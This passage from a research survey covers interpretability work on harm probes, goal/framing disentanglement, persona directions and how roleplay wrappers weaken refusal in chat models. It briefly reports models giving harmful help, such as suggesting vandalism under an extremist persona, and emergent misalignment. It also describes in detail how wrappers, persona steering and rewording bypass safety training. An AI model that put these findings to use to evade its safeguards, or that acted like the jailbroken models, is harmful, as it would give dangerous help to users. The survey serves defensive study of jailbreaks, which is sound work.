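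Removing every verbal cue is hard, even with deliberate effort. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026), Anthropic's model Claude wrote about 520,000 pairs of requests, each with a harmful request and a harmless one that kept as many of its words as possible. A running list recorded words that kept appearing on only one side, so that later pairs could use them on the other. Even so, "never" appeared only in the harmful request in 13,896 more pairs than it appeared only in the harmless one. Further editing roughly halved that excess.

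If only harmful requests come in wrappers, such as jailbreak templates or encodings, a probe can succeed by detecting the wrapper. Wu and Wei prevented this by putting the harmful and harmless requests in each pair in the same public jailbreak template or encoding. A probe that detected only the wrapper would give both requests the same score, but probes on 20 models learned to separate them, with fewer errors in larger models. This is good evidence that probes can detect harm inside a wrapper. However, Wu and Wei kept each pair entirely in training or testing but let the same 261 wrappers appear in both, so the result does not show that a probe can detect harm in a wrapper it wasn't trained on.

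The same problem occurs in lie detection. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected true answers from models acting as an ordinary assistant and false answers from models playing characters such as a flat-earther. The instruction to play a character was enough to predict which answers were false. When they placed both true and false answers after the same character instruction, many of the eight published probes they tested failed.

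They also built tests that reversed the usual correlations. In one, the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false answer followed it, so a probe that tracked instruction-following would label the true answer false and the false one true. Every earlier probe failed at least one of three such tests. A new probe passed all three after training on data that included answers that conflicted with instructions. An equivalent test for harm would put harmless requests in suspicious framings and harmful requests in ordinary ones.

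Random splits can leave the same shortcut in the training and test data. Of the 17 datasets in the main evaluation of *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so a probe could often get the label right by detecting which dataset a prompt came from. Holding out an entire dataset for testing removes that shortcut.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) applied a similar rule within XSTest, where harmful and harmless prompts share alarming words. Tsatsos trained probes on seven groups of prompt types and tested them on the eighth. AUROC was 0.878 to 0.931 in four base models, against 0.728 for the best text-only classifier, so these probes clearly used information beyond the wording.

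The probes' advantage over the text classifier was less secure on OR-Bench, a collection built by other researchers. Their AUROC there was 0.669 to 0.840, against 0.640 for the classifier. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, but no more than 3% of ordinary instructions.

Some of the sharp drop in accuracy that Wang and colleagues found on new collections could reflect a shift in probe scores rather than a loss of the harm signal. Accuracy depends on the threshold, and in Tsatsos's results, a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench, even though the scores still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones more often than not. Such a shift does not explain why rewording harmless requests removed most of the false alarms.

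**Causal tests.** A probe can pass the first four controls and still detect information the model never uses. *Probing the Probes* (2025) finds that accurate linear probes often rely heavily on features that predict a concept but are not causally necessary for it. Neither Schwarz nor Tsatsos intervened on the activations. The reply inversion test and the patching experiment described earlier both intervened on them, and both changed the model's behaviour in ways that correlation alone would not explain.

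A causal test alone is not enough either. Suppose a model with the invented activations refuses whenever the harm number exceeds 0.5. Adding the flawed probe's direction, (3, 1), to a harmless command moves it to (3, 1), and the model refuses. The steering works because the direction has a harm component, although the probe's classifications depend mostly on form. Adding (0, 1), the direction from the balanced training set, also causes refusal but leaves the form unchanged. Researchers therefore need to find a direction with matched data before they can infer what it represents from its effect on behaviour.

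## Learning to split a request's goal from its framing

A harm signal reflects whether a model judges a task harmful, so it cannot show whether the model represents the task separately from its framing. Farzam and colleagues made the most direct attempt to test this. They trained a small network to turn a chat model's activations into two vectors, one for a prompt's goal and one for its framing, and measured how closely each vector tracked the part of the prompt it was meant to represent.

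### Framing as a set of weights

Their account of jailbreaks borrows from research on human attitudes, which treats an opinion as a weighted sum of considerations. A task $T$ has a reward and a penalty on each consideration, and the vectors $r_T$ and $b_T$ list them. The framing $F$ determines how much each consideration counts, through a vector of weights $\omega(F)$. The model's preference for complying with a prompt $X$ is then

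$$\Pi(X) = \omega(F)^{\top}(r_T - b_T),$$

and it complies if $\Pi(X)$ exceeds a threshold $U$ that it learned in training. A plain request gives every consideration a weight of 1.

In an invented example, there are three considerations (help to the user, creative value and danger to others) and the threshold is 0. A story framing triples the weight on creative value and halves the weight on danger.

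| Task | $r_T - b_T$ | Plain, weights (1, 1, 1) | Story, weights (1, 3, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (3, 1, −6) | −2, refuses | 3, complies |
| Harmless | (3, 1, 0) | 4, complies | 6, complies |

The harmful task has a danger payoff of −6 in both the story and the plain request, but the story gives danger less weight, so the model complies. The gap between the final scores of the harmless and harmful tasks also falls from 6 to 3. Goal and framing therefore interact in the final score, even though the payoffs depend only on the task and the weights only on the framing. Similarly, if the difference between harmful and harmless requests shrinks in a real model's later layers, the model could still represent goal and framing separately in earlier layers.

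The formula is close to the competing-objectives hypothesis of Wei and colleagues, since the model identifies the task and the framing changes which considerations matter. The formula cannot represent a framing that hides the task, as a cipher might, because the payoffs stay the same under every framing.

Farzam and colleagues propose this decision model but do not use data to estimate any real language model's weights, payoffs or threshold. If the weights can be chosen freely, the formula can describe almost any switch from refusal to compliance. They also assume that each goal corresponds to exactly one task, which is doubtful for some framings. For example, a film scene in which a locksmith talks about the trade is arguably a different task from a guide to picking locks, even if the two share some information.

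### Pairs that share a goal or a framing

To learn the split, a network needs prompts that share one factor and differ in the other. Farzam and colleagues built GoalFrameBench, a collection of 6,269 prompts, to provide them. Its harmful starting prompts came from an automated attack in which one language model keeps revising a request until another complies. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then wrote up to ten versions of each prompt with the same goal in a new scenario, and up to ten with a new goal in the same scenario. These rewrites make up 5,286 of the prompts. The collection also includes the goals without any framing.

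One harmless goal in the collection is advice on protecting original work from piracy. In one version, the model plays a consultant for a film about a character who guards their work. In another, scriptwriters need a realistic forum post for a documentary drama. To make pairs that share a framing, GPT-4.1 kept the scenario, such as a novelist writing a chapter, and changed what the chapter had to explain.

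Most harmless prompts came from putting a harmless goal into a harmful prompt's scenario, so suspicious framings occur with both kinds of goal. This shared-wrapper control from the previous section prevents the framing vector from succeeding just by detecting harm.

### Two vectors from one activation

The network, ReDAct (short for Representation Disentanglement on Activations), reads the activations of one layer in a chat model whose own weights stay fixed. Two small encoders turn an activation $\Phi$ into a goal vector $v_g$ and a framing vector $v_f$. A decoder $\hat h$ then tries to rebuild the activation from the two. Training minimises the sum

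$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}.$$

**Contrastive loss.** For a batch of $K$ pairs that share a goal, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}^{G}_{\text{contrast}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{e^{s(i,\,i^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(i,\,i^+)/\tau} + \sum_{j} m_{ij}\,e^{s(i,\,j)/\tau}}.$$

Here $s(i,j)$ is the dot product of the goal vectors of prompts $i$ and $j$, and $i^+$ is the partner with the same goal as $i$ but a different framing. The factor $m_{ij}$ is 1 if prompts $i$ and $j$ have different goals and 0 if they have the same one. The constant $\tau$, set to 0.1, magnifies differences in similarity.

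The loss is small when a prompt is much more similar to its partner than to prompts with other goals. If the partner's similarity is 0.9 and the only other prompt's is 0.5, the fraction is $e^9/(e^9+e^5) \approx 0.98$ and the loss is about 0.02. If both similarities are 0.9, the fraction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. A second term applies the same loss to framing vectors, using pairs that share a framing, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}}$ is the sum of the two terms.

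**Orthogonality loss.** The second loss discourages the two vectors of a prompt from pointing along the same line:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left\langle v_g^{(i)}, v_f^{(i)}\right\rangle^2.$$

The dot product of the goal and framing vectors is zero when they are perpendicular, but perpendicular vectors can still contain the same information. If the goal vector is $(a, 0)$ and the framing vector is $(0, a)$, their dot product is zero for every value of $a$, yet each vector can be computed exactly from the other. Farzam and colleagues also added an adversarial classifier to reduce the information each vector contains about the other factor.

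**Reconstruction loss.** The third loss is the squared distance between the original activation and the decoder's version of it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left\lVert \hat h\!\left(v_g^{(i)}, v_f^{(i)}\right) - \Phi^{(i)}\right\rVert^2.$$

It keeps the encoders from discarding information that neither contrastive term rewards.

Farzam and colleagues prove that the best goal vector identifies the goal exactly and the best framing vector identifies the framing, if data is unlimited, $\tau$ approaches zero and the decoder is flexible enough. The proof does not rule out that the goal vector also reveals the framing.

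They also do not aim for a complete split. They conclude that some overlap must remain, because some goals and framings do not fit together and the two vectors have to reconstruct the activations of coherent prompts. They also warn that forcing the overlap lower could erase interactions that help to detect jailbreaks. Their argument shows that the two factors are statistically related, but the vectors could still be exactly perpendicular, as in the $(a, 0)$ and $(0, a)$ example.

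### How cleanly the vectors separate

Farzam and colleagues measured the split with $\eta^2$ (from 0 to 1), the share of a vector's variance that a set of labels explains. A clean split would give each vector a high $\eta^2$ for its own factor and a low $\eta^2$ for the other.

| Model | Goal vector, by goal | Goal vector, by framing | Framing vector, by framing | Framing vector, by goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
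| Llama-2-7B | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Mistral-7B, main text | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Mistral-7B, appendix | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

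In most of these models, the goal vector follows the goal about twice as closely as it follows the framing. The framing vector is much less selective. In Llama-3-8B, framing explains 22% of the framing vector's variance and the goal explains 18%, and in Qwen2-0.5B the difference is only two percentage points. The paper gives two sets of figures for Mistral-7B, and in the second, the framing vector follows the goal slightly more closely than it follows the framing.

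Small values of $\eta^2$ are also hard to interpret without a chance level. If each label covered ten prompts, labels unrelated to the vectors would still explain about 10% of the variance on average. The two sets of labels are probably also related to each other, because each framing occurs with only some of the goals. Part of the apparent leakage may therefore come from the prompt set rather than the activations.

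### Differences between layers

Farzam and colleagues trained a separate copy of ReDAct on each layer and compared the second half of the layers, reasoning that early layers mostly handle surface features of the text. The goal and framing associations peaked at different layers. The researchers take this as a sign that models process the two through distinct pathways, but they do not propose a general order for the peaks.

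ReDAct's loss fell quickly on layers near the output, while layers nearer the input needed many more training steps. This pattern held in all the models they tested, and they suggest that goal and framing become easier to separate as the text moves through the network. But they report that training probably had trouble converging on some layers of Mistral and Llama 3. A low association at one layer could therefore mean that the signal is weak there, or that the copy of ReDAct trained on that layer learned poorly.

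The layer where information is most readable is not necessarily the layer where the model uses it, either. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examined how a model represents its user's expertise. A probe read this best at layer 8, but changing the activations there had no effect on the output. The same change affected the output only from about layer 36 onward. The experiment covered one model and 28 base conversations, so the layer numbers may not apply elsewhere.

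### Readable framing that a model does not use

ReDAct is itself a trained network, and its success shows that a suitable network can recover some information about each factor from the activations. This satisfies readout, the weakest of the three senses of separation, but the chat model may never separate the factors in the same way.

In *Decoded but Unused* (2026), instruction tuning made a model's judgement depend on framing that the model could already represent. The model gave yes-or-no verdicts on 100 moral dilemmas from fiction, each with a sympathetic and a condemning telling of the same event. In the pretrained version of Gemma-3-4B, a probe identified the slant with 92% accuracy, but the slant made no measurable difference to the verdict. After instruction tuning, probe accuracy was about 97%, and a sympathetic telling raised the score for "Yes" relative to "No" by 12.2 logits (the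 raw scores from which a model computes word probabilities).

An ablation then tested whether the framing information was distinct from the verdict. It used the four directions along which the sympathetic and condemning versions differed most at layer 20, after making them perpendicular to the yes-or-no direction. Removing these directions shrank the framing's effect by 82%, while the most effective of 20 random sets of four directions shrank it by 23%. So at that depth the tuned model uses framing information that is distinct from its verdict. This fits the weighting idea in the decision model better than any of the ReDAct results do, although the dilemmas involve judgements about events, not requests that the model might refuse. The ablation also doesn't test whether the model represents the framing separately from the event.

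### A splitter learns what its pairs hold fixed

The meaning of ReDAct's two vectors depends on the pairs in its training data. In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, Wibisono and Wang (2026) encountered this problem with news headlines. They wanted to separate content from style to find which features of a text's style affect an outcome, such as how many students a course description attracts.

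They collected 20,000 headlines and had Llama 3.1 8B write two variants of each, one with the same content in a new style and one with new content in the same style. They then trained a system with losses similar to ReDAct's. It could rebuild the original embeddings well, but what it learned as style was mostly grammar. When they combined the content of a headline about West Australians boasting about their lettuce with the style of a how-to headline about investing, the result was "How to farm in Australian wildlife: Sexy New Zealand". This kept the how-to sentence pattern but lost most of the content of the lettuce headline.

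The instructions explain much of this. Wibisono and Wang told Llama to preserve the "grammatical skeleton" in the same-style variants, and the style vector captured that skeleton. GoalFrameBench has a similar weakness. When GPT-4.1 changed a prompt's goal, it was told to keep the narrative framing, style and tone, and to keep the length and structure roughly similar. A vector that recorded only length and sentence structure would therefore lower the framing loss, as would one that picked up GPT-4.1's writing habits. Training the same encoders on only word counts and prompt length would give a baseline for how much of the split requires a language model's activations. Testing them on prompts by other writers would show whether the split depends on GPT-4.1's habits.

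On a simpler problem, the same method separated content from style more cleanly than in any result in the $\eta^2$ table. Wibisono and Wang generated one-sentence reviews in which the item (a food or a drink) and the adjectives (positive or negative) varied independently. A classifier identified the type of item from the content vector with 100% accuracy and the sentiment with 53%, where chance is 50%. It identified the sentiment from the style vector with 100% accuracy and the type of item with 52%. By contrast, a classifier could identify the type of item from two existing style embeddings with at least 96% accuracy.

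Wibisono and Wang also prove a stronger guarantee than the one for ReDAct. Their content loss requires texts with the same content to have the same content vector in every style, whereas ReDAct's contrastive loss only requires them to be more similar to each other than to other texts. If all three of Wibisono and Wang's losses reach zero, the content vector depends only on content and the style vector only on style. The proof assumes that content and style vary independently, as they did in the reviews. Farzam and colleagues' argument about incoherent combinations implies that the goals and framings of real prompts don't vary independently.

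A less ambitious approach extracts only the part of a prompt that matters for safety. *InDe-LLM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) projects a prompt's embedding into a subspace chosen to leave harmless prompts largely unchanged. This is meant to separate a harmful intention from the innocent context around it, and the model's own concept of harm can then be used to identify the intention. The defence outperformed earlier ones by 27% to 44% across three models and ten attacks. This is indirect evidence that the intention can still be recovered despite its framing but, like the results of a harm probe, it does not establish which task the model has represented.

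ReDAct's decoder could support a more direct test, in which researchers swap the framing vectors of two prompts, rebuild the activations and put them back into the chat model. If the model represents goal and framing separately, the swap should change whether it refuses but not which task it carries out. Farzam and colleagues used the framing vectors only as input to a jailbreak detector called FrameShield.

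## How models represent personas, fiction and hypotheticals

ReDAct learned what counts as framing from specially written prompt pairs. Other researchers have looked for particular kinds of framing directly in a model's activations, by comparing possible events with impossible ones, the model's default persona with hundreds of characters, and the model before and after safety training.

### Plausible, impossible and nonsensical events

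An impossible event can mark a text as fiction. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in language models' activations that track whether an event could happen, using sentences that differ in a single phrase. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable and with fire impossible, while "chilling a drink using yesterday" is nonsense. For each pair of categories, they subtracted the activations at the full stop of one sentence from those at the full stop of its partner and averaged the differences.

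They then used these vectors to sort sentence pairs from three other datasets. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors did as well as or better than the probability the model gave each sentence. The vectors also worked on pairs where sentence probability is misleading, such as research funded by a microscope (nonsense, but with related words) and research funded by a traveller (merely unlikely).

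The vectors matched people's doubts as well as their clear judgements. Lepori and colleagues fitted a simple model to Gemma-2-9B's activations along three of the vectors and used it to predict how many people would call an event possible:

| Someone is about to stay awake for | People who called it possible | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
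| 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Preliminary steering experiments suggest that the vectors can influence what a model writes. Gemma-2-2B normally continued "Someone measured the furniture using a" with "tape measure". After the vector for impossible events was added, its continuations included "telescope" and "microscope".

These directions measure whether a single sentence describes something that could happen in the real world, not whether it belongs to a story. The village baker and the new apprentice in the earlier roleplay example are fictional, but nothing about them is improbable. Many jailbreak wrappers describe equally ordinary scenes, such as a novelist writing a chapter. Lepori and colleagues also did not test sentences inside stories, so their results don't show whether a fantasy setting would make a flying dragon register as probable.

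### What safety training adds

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks and compared its activations before and after, without choosing a contrast in advance. At each layer they fitted a linear map $Wx + b$ from the old activation $x$ to the new one. If training had changed nothing, $W$ would equal the identity matrix $I$, so they split $W - I$ into perpendicular directions and ranked them by how much of the change each one accounted for.

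In later layers, the top-ranked direction predicted whether the model would refuse. To interpret the lesser ones, Pan and colleagues traced the activation along each direction back through the network and gave every word of the prompt a share of the credit. They used the same method to estimate how much each direction at layer 14 contributed to the top direction at layer 25:

| Rank at layer 14 | Words with the most credit | Interpretation | Contribution to the top direction at layer 25 |
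|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The harmful subject | Harm | 0.517 |
| 2 | "Imagine", "fictional", "hypothetical" | Hypothetical narrative | −0.108 |
| 5 | "ChatGPT" | Role-playing | 0.094 |
| 6 | "Imagine", with words of agreement | Imagined scene with a dictated agreeable opening | 0.086 |

The labels are interpretations of a few prominent words, and the role-playing label is the least certain. The direction with that label responds to the name of a chatbot, which Pan and colleagues link to role-playing because it often appears in role-playing jailbreaks.

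Removing a direction is a stronger test. When Pan and colleagues removed the sixth direction, the trained model could no longer refuse an attack that combines an imagined scene with a dictated opening, but it still refused other attacks. They also removed most of the lesser directions together, keeping any that correlated strongly with harmfulness, and the model again refused less. They did not remove the hypothetical direction on its own, so its negative contribution is weak evidence that hypothetical framing lowers refusal.

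For the sixth direction, the framing helped the model refuse, probably because jailbreak wrappers surrounded many of the harmful requests in the training data and none of the harmless ones. A model trained this way can learn to refuse the wrapper, just as a probe can learn to detect it. Pan and colleagues also suspect that the model learned spurious correlations. After training on 80 examples of each attack, it let through at most 12% of the standard jailbreaks they compared, but 42% of prompts reworded to avoid the words that had triggered refusal.

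### The Assistant Axis

A persona can also shape the whole reply. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) for each of 275 roles, from editor and gamer to oracle and ghost, and combined each prompt with 240 questions. A second model judged whether each reply was fully in character. Averaging the activations over the tokens of the accepted replies gave a vector $\mu_k$ for each role $k$. The axis is the difference between the model's default replies and the average role:

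$$a = \mu_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mu_k.$$

A reply's component along $a$ shows how close the model is to its usual persona. The axis also lies close to the direction along which the roles themselves vary most (a cosine above 0.71 at each model's middle layer), so it is not just a product of the subtraction. Roles such as consultant and reviewer are at one end of that direction, and roles such as bard and ghost are at the other.

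Directions that distinguish personas accounted for 19% to 34% of the variance in replies to ordinary chat messages. Lu and colleagues suggest that much of the rest reflects content and syntax. Content could therefore vary separately from persona, but shares of variance can't show that it does.

Persona-based jailbreaks drew harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without the persona. In the case studies, a single jailbreak prompt could move a model away from the Assistant end of the axis. Steering it back towards that end made harmful replies much less common, usually without causing an outright refusal. For example, when Llama was playing an environmental extremist and was asked how to disrupt harmful businesses, it suggested vandalism and cyberattacks without steering, and boycotts with it. Steering kept the topic but changed the task the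 model carried out, so persona and content were not fully independent here.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a persona set up in one exchange affects the next. The first turn assigned a role and asked an unrelated question, and the second asked for something harmful. The further the first reply lay from the Assistant end of the axis, the more often the second was harmful. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so position on the axis explains roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. The axis measures departure from the default persona, whether the character is harmless or malicious. Their defence, activation capping, limits this departure.

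The direction varies with language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Its cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, while two independent English versions had a cosine of 0.969. But when Yoo and colleagues steered the model away from the Assistant during a persona jailbreak, each language's own axis raised the rate of harmful help by only 2.1 percentage points more than the English axis did.

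### Does a persona act before refusal or after it?

A persona could lead to harmful answers by changing how the model judges the request, or by blocking a refusal the model would otherwise have given. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, argue for the second explanation. They instructed Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to be compliant or the opposite, and subtracted the activations to obtain a compliant-persona direction. Adding this direction at layer 20 cut Llama's refusals of 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%. However, they classed 56.2% of all replies as degenerate, a label that includes incoherent text, so not all the replies that weren't refusals were useful to an attacker.

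They then tried to restore refusal while the persona steering was still on:

| Added intervention in Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6% |
| Add the refusal direction at layer 14 | 2.6% |
| Add the refusal direction at layer 22 | 42.8% |
| Remove the persona direction at layer 20 | 96.8% |
| Remove the persona direction at layer 22 | 85.9% |
| Remove a random direction at layer 22 | 1.6% |

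Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal and that the persona stops it from being expressed. The recovery at layer 20 is close to automatic, because the intervention removes the persona vector at the same layer where they added it. Layer 22 is the fairer test, and the result there supports their conclusion. The pattern was weaker in Qwen, where steering lowered refusal from 69.0% to 31.9% and removing the persona direction at layer 22 raised it to 75.7%.

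However, the experiment's design partly determines the answer. The persona vector was added at layer 20, so it could not affect earlier layers. A roleplay wrapper is present from the first layer and could change the model's judgement of the request well before layer 20. Compliance is also an unusual persona because it is by definition nearly the opposite of refusing. The compliance and refusal directions had a cosine of only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, which Zhong and Li take as evidence against simple cancellation. But a long enough vector at either angle would still subtract some of the refusal signal.

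Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, used a real roleplay wrapper and measured the direction it adds to a harmful prompt. In Falcon-Mamba-7B, that direction had a cosine of −0.30 with refusal, so the wrapper pushed somewhat against refusing. Falcon-Mamba is a state-space model, which passes information along in a running state and has no attention. The figure does not carry over to transformers, the attention-based networks behind most chat models:

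| Model | Where the directions come from | Cosine of persona and refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | Output of each block | −0.30 |
| RWKV-6 (recurrent, no attention) | Output of the time-mix step inside each block | −0.49 |
| Mistral-7B | Residual stream | +0.74 |
| Mistral-7B | Attention output | −0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Residual stream | +0.52 or +0.65, in two analyses |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attention output | +0.08 |

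Taken at face value, the positive values mean that the wrapper pushes a transformer towards refusal, even though the wrapper succeeded against Mistral well over half the time. The residual-stream direction may instead mix refusal with other differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. Amplifying this direction mostly produced broken text in these experiments, unlike the residual-stream steering of Arditi and colleagues. The persona and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular at the attention output, so editing one without the other should be easier there.

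Bosco and Srinivasan's ablation also complicates the idea that a persona merely suppresses a refusal the model has already formed. Removing the wrapper's persona direction in Falcon-Mamba lowered the attack's success rate only from 81.5% to 79.5%. They got it down to 17.5% only by also strengthening refusal, in a two-direction defence. Zhong and Li could restore refusal by removing a vector they had added themselves, but a text wrapper evidently does more than add one removable direction.

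### Directions that change during a conversation

All these measurements assume that a direction keeps its meaning as the context changes. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested the assumption on Gemma 3 27B. They asked yes-or-no questions, supplied both possible answers in turn, and trained a probe on the activation at the answer. With $\phi$ as the probe's score, $a_i^{+}$ as the factual answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^{-}$ as the false one, they computed

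$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\right].$$

A positive margin means that factual answers score higher overall. The margin became negative after the user declared it "opposite day" and the model gave a few reversed answers. The margin of a similar probe for ethical answers also changed sign. Both probes may have tracked which answer the model was expected to give, so Lampinen and colleagues retrained the factuality probe with opposite-day examples included, so that its direction had to identify factual answers both with and without the reversal.

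The new direction still flipped in longer conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in another it goes from explaining chakras to describing itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's subject. This happened even when the researchers replayed a script that Gemma had not written. In a scripted debate between two models about whether they were conscious, the representation switched back and forth with the speaker. Lampinen and colleagues therefore attribute the changes to role-play rather than a lasting change in what the model knows.

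Openly fictional stories had much less effect than the conversations. The user asked for a science fiction story, the model supplied one, and the user then asked questions about its subject. A story about a civilisation inside the sun left the margin almost unchanged. One about a conscious language model with Gemma's own name shifted it more, but far less than the conversations did. The stories may have had less effect because they were explicitly labelled as fiction, or because they were over by the time of the questions and the model was no longer speaking as a character. The experiment did not test requests for harmful material within a story, which is how fictional jailbreaks usually work.

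Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found much smaller changes. They had models play historical figures such as Darwin and scored claims that were credible at the time but are now known to be false, such as that an aether carries light. Instructions to play the character changed what the models said but had little effect on the truth probe's scores. Even after Llama 3.3 70B was trained on in-character answers, such claims moved only 0.05 of the way from the typical score for a false statement to that for a true one. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model broadly malicious, moved false claims about historical atrocities 0.28 of the way. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, report that this kind of misalignment and persona-based jailbreaks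 involve overlapping representations of character.

Role-play still had some effect in Sturgeon and colleagues' results. Instructions to play a character lowered the scores of false claims, but for all 15 historical personas, the scores fell less for claims the character would have believed than for similar claims the character would have rejected. The two studies used different models and probes, so the difference between their results has no single obvious cause. One possible cause is that the models' own replies in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations already contained arguments for the disputed claims, while a character description only implies them.

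### The problem for a fixed content direction

A flipped direction is worse for a probe than a weakened one. In the earlier two-number example, a wrapper shrank the contrast between harmful and harmless requests from (4, 0) to (1, 0), and a lower threshold could still separate them. If a role turned the contrast into (−4, 0), the harmless request would score higher than the harmful one, and no threshold would classify both correctly. Testing the probe on unrelated requests would not reveal the problem, since the general questions kept their margin while the relevant ones lost theirs. The direction would then represent something like "what the current speaker would treat as true" or "what the current speaker would treat as harmful", which depends on both content and framing.

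Some effects may appear only when particular content is combined with a particular framing. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) examines models given harmful examples in the prompt, with either a neutral framing or one that encourages the model to follow them. The interaction between content and framing had its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the directions for content (a cosine of about 0.02) and framing (about 0.18), so a probe for content alone would miss it. However, steering along the interaction direction had no clear effect beyond that of control directions, so the interaction direction may not cause the behaviour.

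None of these studies showed a harm direction flipping inside a jailbreak. The ethics probe reversed on opposite day, but the model was also instructed to reverse its answers, and Lampinen and colleagues made only their factuality probe robust to that instruction. They also read their probes after the answer had appeared, so the results don't show whether the model uses those directions to choose an answer. In separate experiments, they steered the model before it answered. In some conversations, the same steering vector changed the model's answers in opposite ways at different points, which suggests that the problem also affects attempts to control the model.

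## What a roleplay wrapper changes between the request and the reply

Chowdhury and colleagues used written roleplay jailbreaks, rather than an added persona vector, and measured the activations before the reply began. The harmful request stays readable inside each wrapper. In the activations, the contrast between harmful and harmless requests mostly survives at the request position but largely disappears at the start of the response. They call this pattern safety-relay attenuation, where the relay is the link between recognising harm and deciding to refuse.

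### Matched requests in four wrappers

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. They tested 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, each with a matched harmless counterpart. The four wrappers present the request as part of an academic threat analysis, a military intelligence briefing, a red-team exercise (a simulated attack that tests defences) or a historical case study. Each wrapper consists of a persona, then a scenario that introduces and quotes the request, then a suffix with the task, rules and answer instructions.

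The models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of harmful requests without a wrapper, depending on the model and benchmark, and 0% to 10.4% with one, averaged over the four wrappers.

For each wrapper, Chowdhury and colleagues divided the requests that a model refused in plain form into a reversed group, which the model stopped refusing when they were wrapped, and a retained group, which it still refused. Comparing the groups shows what correlates with a wrapper's success, but the retained groups are often tiny. On AdvBench, the historical wrapper reversed 393 of Llama's refusals and left 64, while the academic one reversed 453 and left 4. Qwen3 had no retained refusals.

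For most models, the split relied on a screen for typical refusal phrases. By that screen, Gemma refused 52.7% of plain AdvBench requests. In a later run on about half of the requests, with a language model as judge, Gemma refused 98.8%. The choice of requests could explain some of the difference, but the screen may also have put some requests in the wrong group.

### The contrast at two positions

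The main measure is the projection score from the two-number example, $\rho_p = \langle \delta_p, r_p\rangle / \lVert r_p\rVert^2$. It compares the wrapped contrast $\delta_p$ with the plain contrast $r_p$ at each position $p$, and a score of 1 means that the plain contrast survives at full strength. These are the AdvBench results, averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers:

| Model | Request, reversed | Request, retained | Response start, reversed | Response start, retained |
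|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.76 | no group | 0.07 | no group |

The score at the request is about the same whether or not the jailbreak works. At the response start, it is two to three times as high when the model still refuses as when it complies. Even when the model refuses, the wrapper leaves no more than about 30% of the plain contrast there. Scores on HarmBench followed the same ordering but were somewhat higher at the response start.

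A low score can mean that the contrast has become shorter or that it points elsewhere. The score is the product of two numbers:

$$\rho_p = \frac{\lVert\delta_p\rVert}{\lVert r_p\rVert}\cdot\cos(\delta_p, r_p).$$

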